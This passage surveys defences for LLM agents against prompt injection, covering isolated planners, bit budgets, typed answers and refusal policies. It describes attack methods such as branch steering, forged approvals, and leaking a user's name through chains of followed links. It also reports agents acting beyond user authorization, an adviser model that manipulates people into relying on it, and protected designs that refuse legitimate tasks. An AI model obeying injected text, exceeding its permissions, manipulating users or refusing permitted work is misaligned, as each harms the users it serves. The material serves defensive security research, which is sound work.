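An agent that keeps results between requests is vulnerable to the delayed attacks that PerMIT guards against. Suppose a user asks for the details of an invoice on Monday and says on Tuesday, "Pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." The planner then has to plan the payment without reading the saved invoice.

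SPA, the agent that Girrens and Wang built, writes one complete plan for each request. Its plan language has six kinds of step: retrieve a saved result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something to the user, branch, and loop. Later planners receive a description of each saved result, including its format, its purpose and the request that produced it, but not the contents. A later planner can therefore write a plan that retrieves a saved invoice and pays it, without access to the amount or the account number.

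Girrens and Wang tested this by splitting each AgentDojo task into two to five successive requests. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. Including cases in which the earlier request had saved nothing suitable lowered these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. On these tasks, showing the planner the saved contents raised task completion only slightly, from 62.5% to 65.9%.

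The label checks reduced completion much more. SPA checks the whole plan before it runs and rejects it if untrusted data could reach a tool that requires trusted input. Every step inside a branch also inherits the label of the branch's condition. If payments require trusted input, SPA therefore rejects a plan that pays an invoice only when an untrusted email gives an amount below 500 euros, even though the plan language can express that condition. With the checks on, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split tasks and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original ones. On the original tasks, the checks stopped about half of all runs before they began.

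Those checks added little measurable security, because the plans alone had already held attacks to 0.4% on the original tasks. But the attack in the test was not designed to lie dormant in saved results, and Girrens and Wang say it tests that danger only weakly. All their runs used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, which may have planned less well than a larger one.

A fixed plan protects an agent only if the request behind it is trustworthy, and a request from another agent may not be. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested groups of agents that each ran CaMeL separately. In one attack, a coordinating agent copied text from a website into its instructions for a Slack agent, whose planner then wrote the attacker's action into its program. Every successful attack moved untrusted data into another agent's instructions. No attack succeeded against a redesigned version that sends instructions and data through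 separate channels. The redesigned version still failed some harmless tasks, partly because each agent had to fix its plan in advance and partly because the agents could no longer communicate freely.

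## Agents that may pass only a few bits across the barrier

CaMeL's planner writes its program without receiving any information from untrusted data, while an ordinary agent's planner reads all of it. In some newer designs, the quarantined model may send the planner a short answer, such as "yes" or "billing". The planner can then adapt to an email without reading it, but the number of possible answers limits how much it can adapt.

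### Counting plans

One bit is the most that the answer to a yes-or-no question can carry, and *k* bits can distinguish at most 2^*k* cases. Suppose a planner learns at most *k* bits of untrusted data during a task. If the trusted data and the model's random choices stay fixed, only those bits can change its plan, so it can follow at most 2^*k* plans. Now suppose the untrusted data can present *N* situations, no two of which the same plan solves. The planner needs a separate plan for each, so

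2^*k* ≥ *N*, which means *k* ≥ log₂ *N*.

The same bound holds if *N* is the smallest number of plans that together cover every situation. This version includes cases that comparing situations in pairs would miss, such as the confidential calendar with one busy day among three. Two plans are enough for that calendar, because the assistant can offer Tuesday if Monday is busy and Monday otherwise, so the planner needs one bit. If one plan covers every situation, the task is data-independent and the planner needs no bits.

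Suppose the office assistant has to forward a customer's email to sales, billing, repairs, complaints or personnel. The planner needs at least log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.3. Three yes-or-no questions are enough, and so is one multiple-choice question with five options. With two bits, the planner can reach only four departments. If all five are equally likely, it will send at least a fifth of the emails to the wrong place, however good its model is. A batch of 20 emails needs about 46 bits. If a tool chose the department itself, the planner would need no bits, but the sender could still influence where the email went.

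Software repair has no such short code, because a bug report can describe any fault in the program and any behaviour that should replace it. Even if a report only specifies the wording of a new 40-character error message in lower-case letters and spaces, there are 27^40 possible messages. A planner that has to write the message itself needs about 190 bits to distinguish them. But many reports need far fewer bits, because the planner can read the trusted source code and run its tests. The bound depends only on the possibilities that trusted data leave open, so a file name and a line number may be enough for the planner to find an obvious mistake.

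### Answers of a fixed type

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2026) lets a quarantined model return only whole numbers, decimal numbers, Booleans, and choices from a list that the designer has checked, or several of these together. The design excludes free text because it could contain an instruction to the planner. It also keeps returned lists short, since a long list of numbers could spell out a message.

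A single number can cause the same problem, because a whole number with no upper limit can encode a text of any length. The bound of 2^*k* plans then no longer applies, and security depends on the planner not decoding the number. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026), which presents a similar design for browsing, requires a minimum and a maximum for every number, so a whole number from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits.

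The labels in FIDES can include a data type, and Costa and colleagues order the types by capacity:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string,

where "enum" is a choice from a fixed list. A policy can therefore accept an untrusted Boolean in the decision to make a payment but reject an untrusted string. The weakness of this scheme is that the join of two Boolean labels is still a Boolean label, although two answers can carry two bits. After 20 yes-or-no questions, the planner may have learned enough to distinguish a million cases, and the label is the same as after one. As *Trident* points out, FIDES keeps no running total.

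### Three agents that use typed answers

Jacob and colleagues built three agents for tasks that a fully isolated planner cannot do well. Each pair of figures gives the result for an ordinary agent, then for the protected one.

| Agent | What the quarantined model returns | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
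| Scheduling meetings | A list of one-hour slots in a given week | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | The kind of bug, the size of the fix, and file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Scheduling suits this method because a suggested time is already a choice from a short list, and each suggested one-hour slot carries about six bits. The meeting's description stays in a variable that the planner cannot read.

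The shopping result is weaker evidence, because an agent that ignored the reviews might have done equally well. The planner receives the median scores for how strongly the reviews support the product and how relevant they are, but the benchmark grades agents on finding a product with the right features and price. It includes no reviews, so Jacob and colleagues generated them with GPT-4o.

For bug fixing, the quarantined agent reads the report, investigates the code and fills in a form. A second agent, which sees only the form and a clean copy of the code, drafts three repair plans. A quarantined judge with access to the report returns the number of the best plan, and a final agent carries it out. The judge's choice among three plans adds only 1.6 bits of information and passes on none of the report's text. This system's success rate on the 180 tasks was still 23 percentage points lower than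 the ordinary agent's. Jacob and colleagues attribute the gap to how much the reports' natural-language context matters. They also needed considerable testing to find a suitable form, and each new kind of task may need its own form.

An agent restricted to typed answers cannot complete some tasks, because its planner needs an answer that no designer could list in advance. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* gives the example of finding a software contributor's full name. When the paper's agent reports that it cannot complete a task with typed answers, the system lets the quarantined model propose free text. The user sees the question, the source and the proposed answer, and can approve, reject or edit the answer.

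### Short hints in plain text

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) limits the length of a message instead of its type. The system pairs a Safe Agent, which can run commands and edit code but cannot read the bug report, with an Explore Agent, which can read the report but cannot act. At each step, the Explore Agent sees what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a short hint. The hint only has to contain what the Safe Agent needs for its next move, and no designer has to write a form for the Explore Agent to fill in.

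With hints of up to 100 characters, the pair solved 62.5% of 232 repair tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary agent using the same model, GPT-5.2. Without communication, the Safe Agent solved none. Short text hints therefore seem to preserve much of what Jacob and colleagues' form lost, although the two studies used different sets of tasks.

Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters. Longer hints raised both task success and attack success. The task results come from only 20 repair tasks, each worth five percentage points, which is too few to identify the best limit precisely. To measure attack success, they assumed that the attacker fully controlled the Explore Agent, and they ran an automated search ten times for a hint that would make the Safe Agent perform a harmful action. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the pair cost about twice as much to run as the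 ordinary agent.

A 100-character hint written with 95 printable characters can carry about 657 bits, and the Explore Agent can send one at every step. The counting argument therefore gives a bound on the number of plans that is far too large to be useful. Twin Agent's security depends instead on the assumption that short injections rarely persuade a strong model, and on a detector that screens each hint.

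Simple injections never succeeded against the pair on the repair tasks, while 97% succeeded against the ordinary agent. Hu and colleagues then optimised hints to persuade the Safe Agent, and planted instructions in the bug reports telling the Explore Agent to copy them. In a separate test, the Explore Agent always obeyed. Over full runs, the detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and in 11 of those 57 the Safe Agent carried out the attacker's action, a success rate of 4.7% across all tasks. Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, and the attack never succeeded again. They conclude that the 11 successes were random. But if the attack had a 4.7% chance of succeeding in every run, it would fail in all 55 repeats about 7% of the time. They accept that any successful attack is a security failure and that the design has no formal guarantee.

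### A budget for the whole task

Trident does have such a guarantee, because it counts every bit that reaches its planner. It uses three models: a planner that chooses tool calls without reading untrusted text, a data model that answers the planner's questions about that text, and a policy model that writes rules from trusted inputs alone. An ordinary program, the monitor, checks everything the models produce.

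Before the task starts, an administrator sets an influence budget β and a feedback budget σ, both in bits. The monitor charges each answer to β according to the number of possible answers:

| Question to the data model | Charge in bits |
|---|---|
| Is this true? | 1 |
| Which of *k* categories fits? | log₂ *k* |
| Which of *n* candidates matches, if any? | log₂(*n* + 1) |
| How many are there, up to *N*? | log₂(*N* + 1) |
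| Extract a value or write a text, and keep it hidden | 0 |

The feedback budget covers signals such as whether a call succeeded. Each signal uses one bit of the budget if it might depend on hidden data. The monitor sets each deduction before it reads the answer, because otherwise the remaining budget could itself leak information.

In one test run, the user asks the agent to choose between two equipment suppliers and pay the cheapest one that can deliver on time, into the account used for earlier payments. An attacker has added a different account number to one of the offers. The planner queries whether each supplier can meet the deadline, which uses two bits. Only one can, so the planner queries which of six past transactions was with that supplier, using another 2.8 bits, and pays the account in that transaction. The attacker's text could have changed the answer about the deadline, but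 it could not have put a new account number into any answer.

*Trident* proves that all possible attacker inputs together can produce at most

2^(β+σ) observable traces,

rounded down to a whole number. A trace is the record of the planner's requests, the monitor's replies and the calls that ran, without the hidden contents. The proof arranges the possible runs as a tree that branches at each charged reply. Suppose a reply has *d* possible values and costs *c* bits, so that *d* ≤ 2^*c*, and the run has *r* bits left before the charge. If each branch leads to at most 2^(*r*−*c*) different endings, then all of them together lead to at most

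*d* · 2^(*r*−*c*) ≤ 2^*c* · 2^(*r*−*c*) = 2^*r*

endings. Working back from the ends of the tree to its start, where *r* = β + σ, gives the theorem. This is the counting argument again, extended to planners that choose each question in the light of earlier answers. If both budgets are zero, the bound is a single trace, so the plan satisfies noninterference.

The theorem holds for any models, even malicious ones. It compares runs with the same random choices and user decisions. It assumes that no other information, including timing, reaches the planner, and that every tool correctly declares what it reads and changes. Lean has checked the proofs, but they cover a mathematical model of the monitor. Separate checks cover only selected parts of the Python code.

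### How many bits real tasks use

On ReplanInject, the benchmark in which most plans depend on untrusted content, the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. Even a total of 24 bits allows almost 17 million traces, too many for anyone to inspect.

The budgets also did not affect the main test results, because the researchers set them too high to take effect. When injections were present and every approval request was granted, Trident completed 54% to 74% of the tasks, and 3.4% to 4.8% of the attacks succeeded. No attack succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's call. *Trident* attributes these results to the policies, the user's review and hiding the text.

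To estimate the effect of tighter budgets, the researchers replayed the recorded runs with a cap of 32 bits on each. With GPT-4.1, task completion fell from 54.2% to 49.0%, and successful attacks fell from 4.1% to 3.1% if the user approved everything. With the other three models, completion fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, and successful attacks fell to between 0.5% and 1.8%. A planner that knew about the cap might have asked fewer questions, so the real drop in completion could be smaller.

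Most of Trident's failures had little to do with the barrier. The researchers read the records of 48 failed runs and found only one that failed because the planner needed hidden text. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool. In another 18, the data model answered incorrectly or the planner stopped too early. Better models could therefore complete many more of these tasks without receiving any free text. But the benchmark covers office work with a fixed set of tools, where short answers are often enough, so it provides little evidence about work such as software repair.

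### Few bits can still do great harm

The main objection to all these designs is that a limit on bits restricts how many plans an attacker can choose from, but not how much damage the worst plan can do. If a planner pays an invoice whenever the quarantined model answers "yes", an attacker needs only one bit to trigger the payment. Sorting 20 emails among five departments takes 46 bits, but the worst result may be a few delayed replies.

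Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering, because false information sends the agent down a harmful branch of a legitimate plan. In their example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie banner. The plan includes a step for closing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's website.

Hidden values can do harm without using any bits. Trident deducts no bits from the budget for an invoice amount that stays in a variable, even though an attacker may have changed it. The budget must therefore be combined with limits on the agent's actions. In one of *Trident*'s examples, the agent may make only one payment, of at most $5,000, to one of three suppliers on file. A false answer can still send the money to the wrong supplier, but not to the attacker's account.

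A small budget is most useful when an operator can examine everything it allows. Three bits allow at most eight plans for a given request, and the operator could check that all eight are acceptable. But small budgets add up across tasks, so 100 tasks with 20 bits each can pass 2,000 bits.

### An adviser that increases reliance on itself

An AI system that can only give advice has no tools to misuse, but people may act on what it tells them. "Boxing" is the older name for restricting a system this way to make it safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies what happens when the adviser's messages also change how much a person relies on it.

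In the model, ε is the probability that the person follows the advice in a given round. Otherwise, the person does what they would have done anyway. Reliance changes according to

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ),

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how strongly the current message builds it. A plain answer has η = 0, while a flattering message might have a higher value.

Suppose a safety check before deployment establishes that ε, the probability that a person follows the adviser's advice, is low, and that no message can shift the person's next action by more than ε. Oberman proves that every message passes the second part of this check because of how ε is defined. But the adviser can raise ε over time. So for a boxed adviser, no limit that depends only on the starting value of ε, and not on how long the relationship lasts, can rule out the person losing almost everything they could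 otherwise have secured.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The adviser can recommend anything the person could do.
- When people do not follow the advice, its content has no effect on their choice.
- Reliance does not fade, so δ = 0.
- The adviser maximises approval from the user, and reliance increases approval.
- The adviser values future approval enough to give up some now.

To make the last condition exact, let γ be the weight that the adviser gives to the next round relative to the current one. Let *c* be the approval it loses by sending a message that builds reliance, and α the approval that full reliance would add in each round. Building reliance then pays if

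γ > *c* / (αη + *c*).

In Oberman's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard but valuable task and an easy, worthless one. Left alone, the person would always choose the hard task. An adviser can send three messages. Two recommend the easy task, and one of these also builds reliance. The third endorses the person's own choice. With α = 1, *c* = 0.1 and η = 0.01, building reliance benefits the adviser if γ is above about 0.91. At γ = 0.95, an adviser that starts with no influence does best by building reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time and loses the same share of the value. At γ = 0.99, both shares rise to about 90%. Three messages carry at most 1.6 bits per round, so a narrow channel does not prevent the loss.

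In the model, following bad advice never makes the person trust the adviser less. This leaves out an important defence, since many people would notice that they had stopped doing anything valuable. Oberman presents the theorem as a limit on what a check at deployment can certify, not as a prediction that the loss will always be large.

Two other safeguards do better in the model. A cap on ε that the conversation cannot change limits how much of the person's future control the adviser can take away. Erasing the adviser's influence at regular intervals can remove its incentive to build reliance. In the example with γ = 0.95, the adviser's best policy never builds reliance if sessions last 15 rounds, but does if they last 16. However, a cap also limits good advice, and a reset discards useful memory. Neither safeguard recovers what the person has already lost by following bad advice.

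## Decisions that turn on claims the agent cannot verify

A narrow channel limits how much an outsider can tell the planner, but it doesn't ensure that the information is true. Suppose the office assistant handles travel refunds, and an employee's email says the department head has approved one. The planner has written a program that pays if the head approved and refuses otherwise. The quarantined model reads the email and answers "yes" whether the approval is real or forged, so a forged approval sends money to the wrong person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* classifies this as branch steering, not a breach of its guarantee, because its planners fix both branches in advance.

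### A true approval and a forged one

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. Their formal version divides what the agent observes in a situation *w* into verified evidence *z* and unverified information *u*:

*O*(*w*) = (*z*(*w*), *u*(*w*)).

The observation *O* includes everything the agent has when it decides, such as its memory, the tool results and the outcome of any checks. Suppose the head approved the refund in one situation, and the sender made the approval up in another. The emails are identical and no verified evidence contradicts either, so *O* is the same in both situations.

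Let *p* be the probability that the agent pays after this observation. By the indistinguishability argument, *p* cannot differ between the two situations. The agent therefore pays the forgery with probability *p* and refuses the true request with probability 1 − *p*, and

*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1.

At least one of the two error rates is one half or more. A better model may have a different *p*, but that doesn't change the sum of the two rates. Slight differences in the evidence reduce that sum only slightly, as with approximate noninterference.

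### Worst case and average cost

This bound concerns the worse of two error rates, but an operator usually cares about total cost. Suppose 2% of the emails that look like this one are forged. Paying a forged request loses 500 euros, and refusing a genuine one costs 20 euros in staff time.

| Rule | Forgeries paid | Genuine requests refused | Average cost per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 100% | 0% | €10.00 |
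| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | €14.80 |
| Always refuse | 0% | 100% | €19.60 |

Flipping a coin has the lowest worst-case error rate, but it costs more than always paying. An assistant that always pays will pay every forgery, yet it still makes the right decision 98% of the time. So the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that performs well on average.

But the average depends on the share of forgeries, which attackers control. Refusing becomes cheaper than paying once that share rises above 20/520, or about 3.8%, and an assistant that always pays gives attackers a reason to send more forgeries. An operator who cannot estimate the share can still compare the worst outcomes, which are a loss of 20 euros per email for always refusing and 500 euros for always paying.

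### Does an indistinguishable pair always remain?

The theorem covers one pair of situations under one way of checking claims, which is not enough to justify the word "always" in the paper's title. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the result to every verification procedure and every budget for running it, but they assume that each procedure leaves at least one pair of situations it cannot distinguish. They argue informally for this assumption on the grounds that an attacker can invent new contexts endlessly, while any given check covers only some of them.

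That is plausible for an assistant that may do anything a persuasive email could justify, but less so for a particular decision. Each check may miss some claim without there being any one claim that all checks miss. An operator worried about refunds needs a check that covers refund approvals, even if it covers nothing else. If the verified evidence alone determines whether a refund is appropriate, then no pair of situations can share the same evidence but call for different decisions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that checks can resolve particular cases, and they do not regard defences as futile.

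A digital signature distinguishes the real refund email from the forged one if the forger does not have the department head's key. This works well for refunds because the head's statement is itself the approval. A signature settles much less when the claim is about the world. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that authentication establishes where a message came from, not whether it is correct. A sales manager may sign an email saying that a client is threatening to leave and still be wrong.

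The signature also has to cover details such as the amount and the claim number. If the head signs only "refund approved", the employee can attach the same message to a second claim. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) lists this reuse, called replay, among the attacks that an authorization scheme must resist. It also notes that its own scheme can prove that someone authorized a request but does not tie that proof to what the agent then runs.

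An approval record can make that connection. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), the user signs a fingerprint of the exact action, and each approval permits at most one execution. The paper uses Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that an action runs only if the user approved that same action beforehand. The proof holds even if the agent chooses every call and every explanation, but it assumes that people decide from the trusted fields on the approval card, not from what the agent tells them, and that the agent cannot enrol with the system before the user does. For refunds, a forged email would have no matching approval record.

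A call-back tells the pair apart if the assistant takes the head's number from the staff directory instead of the email, and if the head answers in time. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026), in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, automate a similar idea in SA-CUA, an agent that operates a computer through its screen. A component that has not seen the untrusted value derives the expected value from trusted sources, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but cannot make it accept a value they chose. In one run, a forum thread linked to a copy of a software plugin under a misspelled developer name. The link did not match the model's prior knowledge, a GitHub search confirmed the correct name, and the agent installed the real plugin. The method depends on reliable sources, and Seip and colleagues treat GitHub as an authority although anyone can publish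 there.

All these checks depend on honest people supplying the evidence. If half the genuine approvals still arrive as unsigned emails with no record, the assistant faces the original dilemma for every unsigned email.

### Contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, to describe which claims need checking. In this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context, and each flow has five parameters. The table lists these parameters for the refund, with evidence that could confirm each one.

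| Parameter | In the refund example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee who makes the request | A signature |
| Receiver | Whoever owns the bank account | The payroll file |
| Subject | The person whose trip it was | The travel booking |
| Information type | A claim for money already spent, not an advance | Receipts |
| Transmission principle | Refunds need the head's approval | The approval record |

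On this view, an injection gives one of the parameters a false value that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The forged approval therefore counts as an injection, even though it contains no command for a filter to find.

The agent can also get every parameter right and still misjudge whether the action is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and the company may lose the account. If this is true, confirming serves the user. An approval record would not help, because the argument rests on the user's interests, not anyone's permission.

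Contextual integrity helps sort claims by the evidence they need, but it does not settle the cases, because people and organisations disagree about the norms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn against treating it as a solution.

Two experiments without an attacker show how much an agent's decisions depend on what the user has said. In the first, a user delegated one kind of work, and a colleague then asked the agent for something outside it. Three leading models complied in 29.9% to 36.2% of 300 scenarios. When the agent had already handled between one and ten legitimate requests from that colleague, the rates fell to between 7.0% and 24.5%. The models carried out more than 91% of permitted requests either way.

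In the second, one email thread combined a task the user had authorized with an outside message the user had not. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user added that outside messages needed their approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. The pairwise theorem does not explain these failures, because a single sentence from the user prevented most of them.

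### 4,200 pairs of emails

The main experiment used 4,200 pairs of emails written by a language model. The emails in each pair are similar in length, tone and subject, and differ in one clause. In the first email, the clause falsely states that the assistant already has permission to reply. The user has asked only for a summary or something similar, so the assistant should not reply. In the second, the clause is a neutral phrase, such as an invitation to let the assistant respond, and the user has allowed replies.

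Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran existing prompt-injection classifiers on the pairs and measured their AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the classifiers scored between 0.43 and 0.59.

The agents also did poorly. The version of LLaMA-3.3-70B trained to resist injections replied without the user's permission even more often than the standard version. Such training teaches a model to separate instructions from data, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that it can also degrade behaviour that the user did authorize. Newer models varied widely. The table shows how often four of them replied without permission to the original emails and to versions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as the attacker, had revised to be more convincing.

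| Model | Original emails | Revised emails |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

The 96.7% figure is the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once in up to 45 attempts. Claude's low rate on the original emails was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave against someone who kept trying. The other models received the emails that had worked best on Claude, without further revision.

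The theorem applies only when two situations look the same to the agent, so these results do not confirm it. Here the texts differ by a clause, which a better classifier could in principle detect, and the users' requests differ as well. An assistant that replied only when its own user had allowed it would get every pair right without judging the email. The instructions in the test with revised emails also made errors more likely. The agent had to consider common norms of communication as well as the user's wishes, and it was not allowed to ask the user before sending, which would have been the simplest way to get the missing evidence.

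### When the task is to judge the text

Sometimes the user wants the untrusted text to influence the result. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews submitted papers. A submitted paper might claim that leading experts regard it as the best work in its field. The claim contains no instruction and triggers no tool call, but it may raise the paper's score.

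Qu and colleagues call the missing protection judgment integrity. Let *q* be the user's request, *d* the submitted paper and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's verdict. Let δ be an addition to the paper that does not change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every such δ,

where *d* ⊕ δ is the paper with the addition. Noninterference would demand the same verdict for every possible paper, which makes reviewing pointless. Judgment integrity allows the verdict to depend on the paper's merits and excludes only the influence of irrelevant text.

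Isolation cannot stop untrusted text from influencing an agent's judgment. In a design like CaMeL or FIDES, a quarantined model could read a paper and return a score from 1 to 10. The paper then cannot make the agent send mail, and the score carries at most 3.4 bits, but a flattering sentence in the paper can still raise the score from 5 to 8. Qu and colleagues examined eleven defences and found that none guarantees judgment integrity. Five offer partial protection, mostly by detecting or removing suspicious text, and six, including CaMeL, offer none.

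No theorem rules out judgment integrity, since a perfect reviewer would have it. A reviewer that gave every paper a 5 would also have it, so the property does not guarantee accurate verdicts. But software can identify irrelevant additions only if it already has the conclusion that a correct review would reach. Qu and colleagues concede that the property is harder to formalise than rules about tool calls, but defend it as a target for evaluating defences, much as formal verification sets goals that most programs do not meet.

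The pairwise theorem applies again when evidence can be fabricated. Suppose two papers have identical texts, but one team ran its experiment and the other invented the data. A reviewer that sees only the text must accept both with the same probability, however well it ignores flattery. It might be able to tell them apart if it had access to the raw data or if someone tried to repeat the experiment.

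### Refusing by default

People who build isolated agents can reply that the assistant in the refund example should refuse. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an authorized user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and outside content cannot expand the agent's permissions. An email reporting an approval therefore doesn't authorize the refund, even when the report is accurate. The assistant should refuse in both situations, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

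In FIDES, Costa and colleagues used a policy that allows a consequential call only if the decision to make it is trusted. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for browser agents, applies a similar rule to orders and money transfers and also requires the inputs to be trusted. If untrusted information could have influenced the call, the user has to approve it.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* also gives a formal argument for refusal. It proves that if a monitor silently denies every call an injection could make, starting when the agent first reads untrusted data, then an injection that requests a single call is harmless whatever the agent's plan. The theorem assumes that the agent never gets those tools back. An assistant that serves one request after another needs them back, and a second theorem covers that case only if the model cannot keep following injected instructions forever.

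This reply sets *p* to 0, which puts all the error on genuine requests, so it does not refute Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian. The dispute is over whether refusing those requests counts as an error. The reply is right about security, because an agent that rejects a true claim has not let an attacker do anything. But the employee still has not received the refund, and the position paper describes the loss of legitimate tasks as an open problem.

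That loss can be large. *Flowsh* (2026) presents a command shell that tracks where an agent's data came from. Without human approvals, its agent completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data. Seip and colleagues report that SA-CUA completed about half of 99 harmless web tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 91% to 92%. SA-CUA failed, for example, when asked to send 100 dollars to a shop using "the correct account number", which appeared only on an untrusted page. Seip and colleagues write that such tasks "cannot be completed safely by design" and that safety requires restrictions of this kind.

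This trade-off looks reasonable when the alternative is an agent that pays strangers. In another of the paper's suites, which tests attacks that replace a value the user needs, SA-CUA completed 50.9% of the tasks with one model and 69.2% with another. The unprotected agent completed 53.4% and 60.3%, respectively, and attacks succeeded against it in 43.6% and 38.5% of the tasks. No attacks succeeded against SA-CUA. The extra caution did little to reduce task completion in this suite because an agent that accepts the attacker's value usually fails the user's task anyway.

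Refusal is less useful for the paper reviewer, because the agent cannot review a submission without letting it influence the verdict. An operator can have an editor decide on acceptance, rather than sending acceptance letters automatically based on the agent's score, but the editor will still read a score that the submission may have inflated.

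## Using the results to decide what to deploy

To decide whether to impose a restriction, an operator who knows exactly which tasks it rules out also needs to know what those tasks are worth, how often attacks succeed without the restriction, and whether a person can make the decisions that the agent is not allowed to make.

### Isolate, detect or ask

Some people, including Willison, would isolate the agent by design and accept that it can't do some tasks. Attackers look for whatever works, he argues, so if 1% of attacks get through, an attacker will find one of them. He writes in his collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that in application security "99% is a failing grade". OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* similarly advises developers that untrusted data should never directly drive an agent, and that only specific structured fields, such as a choice from a fixed list, should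 pass from one step to the next.

Others rely on trained models and several layers of detection, because people often want agents to do the tasks that isolation rules out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks each tool call a programming agent makes and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Business customers who adopted it produce about 25% more code changes, although they may differ from other customers in other ways. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) adds that a person who reviews every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

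A third group would isolate the agent and send the remaining decisions to a person. Kolluri and colleagues point out that many agents already ask for approval before every consequential call. An agent that tracks labels can skip asking when the labels show that the call complies with the policy.

None of the companies says it has eliminated prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) calls it "a frontier security challenge", and its help page *Elevated Risk labels* says the industry's safeguards do not yet fully address it. Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre goes further and treats the weakness as inherent in language models. This difference affects planning, because "not yet" implies that a better model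 might remove the need for isolation.

The best evidence for detection comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without the classifier, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average, so most of the resistance came from the models. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's own automatic review.

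These rates are low, but the attacks had been tuned on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to the models under test. An attacker can also keep trying. At a success rate of 0.09%, 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one success. In a separate exercise with Apollo Research, the classifier missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

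Willison doubts that any classifier can stop an attack in which a software package contains an instruction for the agent to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals the user's data. Many legitimate packages contain the same kind of instruction. Unless the classifier can find out what the helper does, the indistinguishability argument applies, and the classifier has to allow both the malicious helper and the legitimate one or block both.

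### The lethal trifecta

Many users can't analyse their agent in this much detail. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives them a simple rule, which is never to combine three capabilities in one agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate with outsiders

An attacker can otherwise plant an instruction to find the data and send it out.

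The rule amounts to an informal claim that no agent with all three capabilities can guarantee the secrecy of its data. Unlike the theorems, it is about existing models, and Willison bases it on their known inability to tell reliably whose instructions they are reading. Removing any one capability prevents the theft for any model, because without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot reach the agent, and without a channel the data cannot leave.

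Willison's rule is too strict as a general claim about agents. FIDES can hold private mail, receive mail from strangers and send messages, yet a stranger's email cannot determine who receives a message, because the planner gets only a variable name in place of the email's text. Willison knows of such designs, but he wrote the rule for end users who combine ready-made tools and cannot build a barrier between them.

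The rule is also too loose, because it covers only theft. An agent that cannot contact anyone can still delete files on an attacker's instructions.

It can also be hard to tell whether a channel is closed. Willison describes a web tool in Claude that could open only addresses the user had typed, addresses from a search, and links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet and an instruction to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. By following the links, Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Each choice among 26 letters carries about 4.7 bits, so a short sequence of links is enough to reveal a name. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

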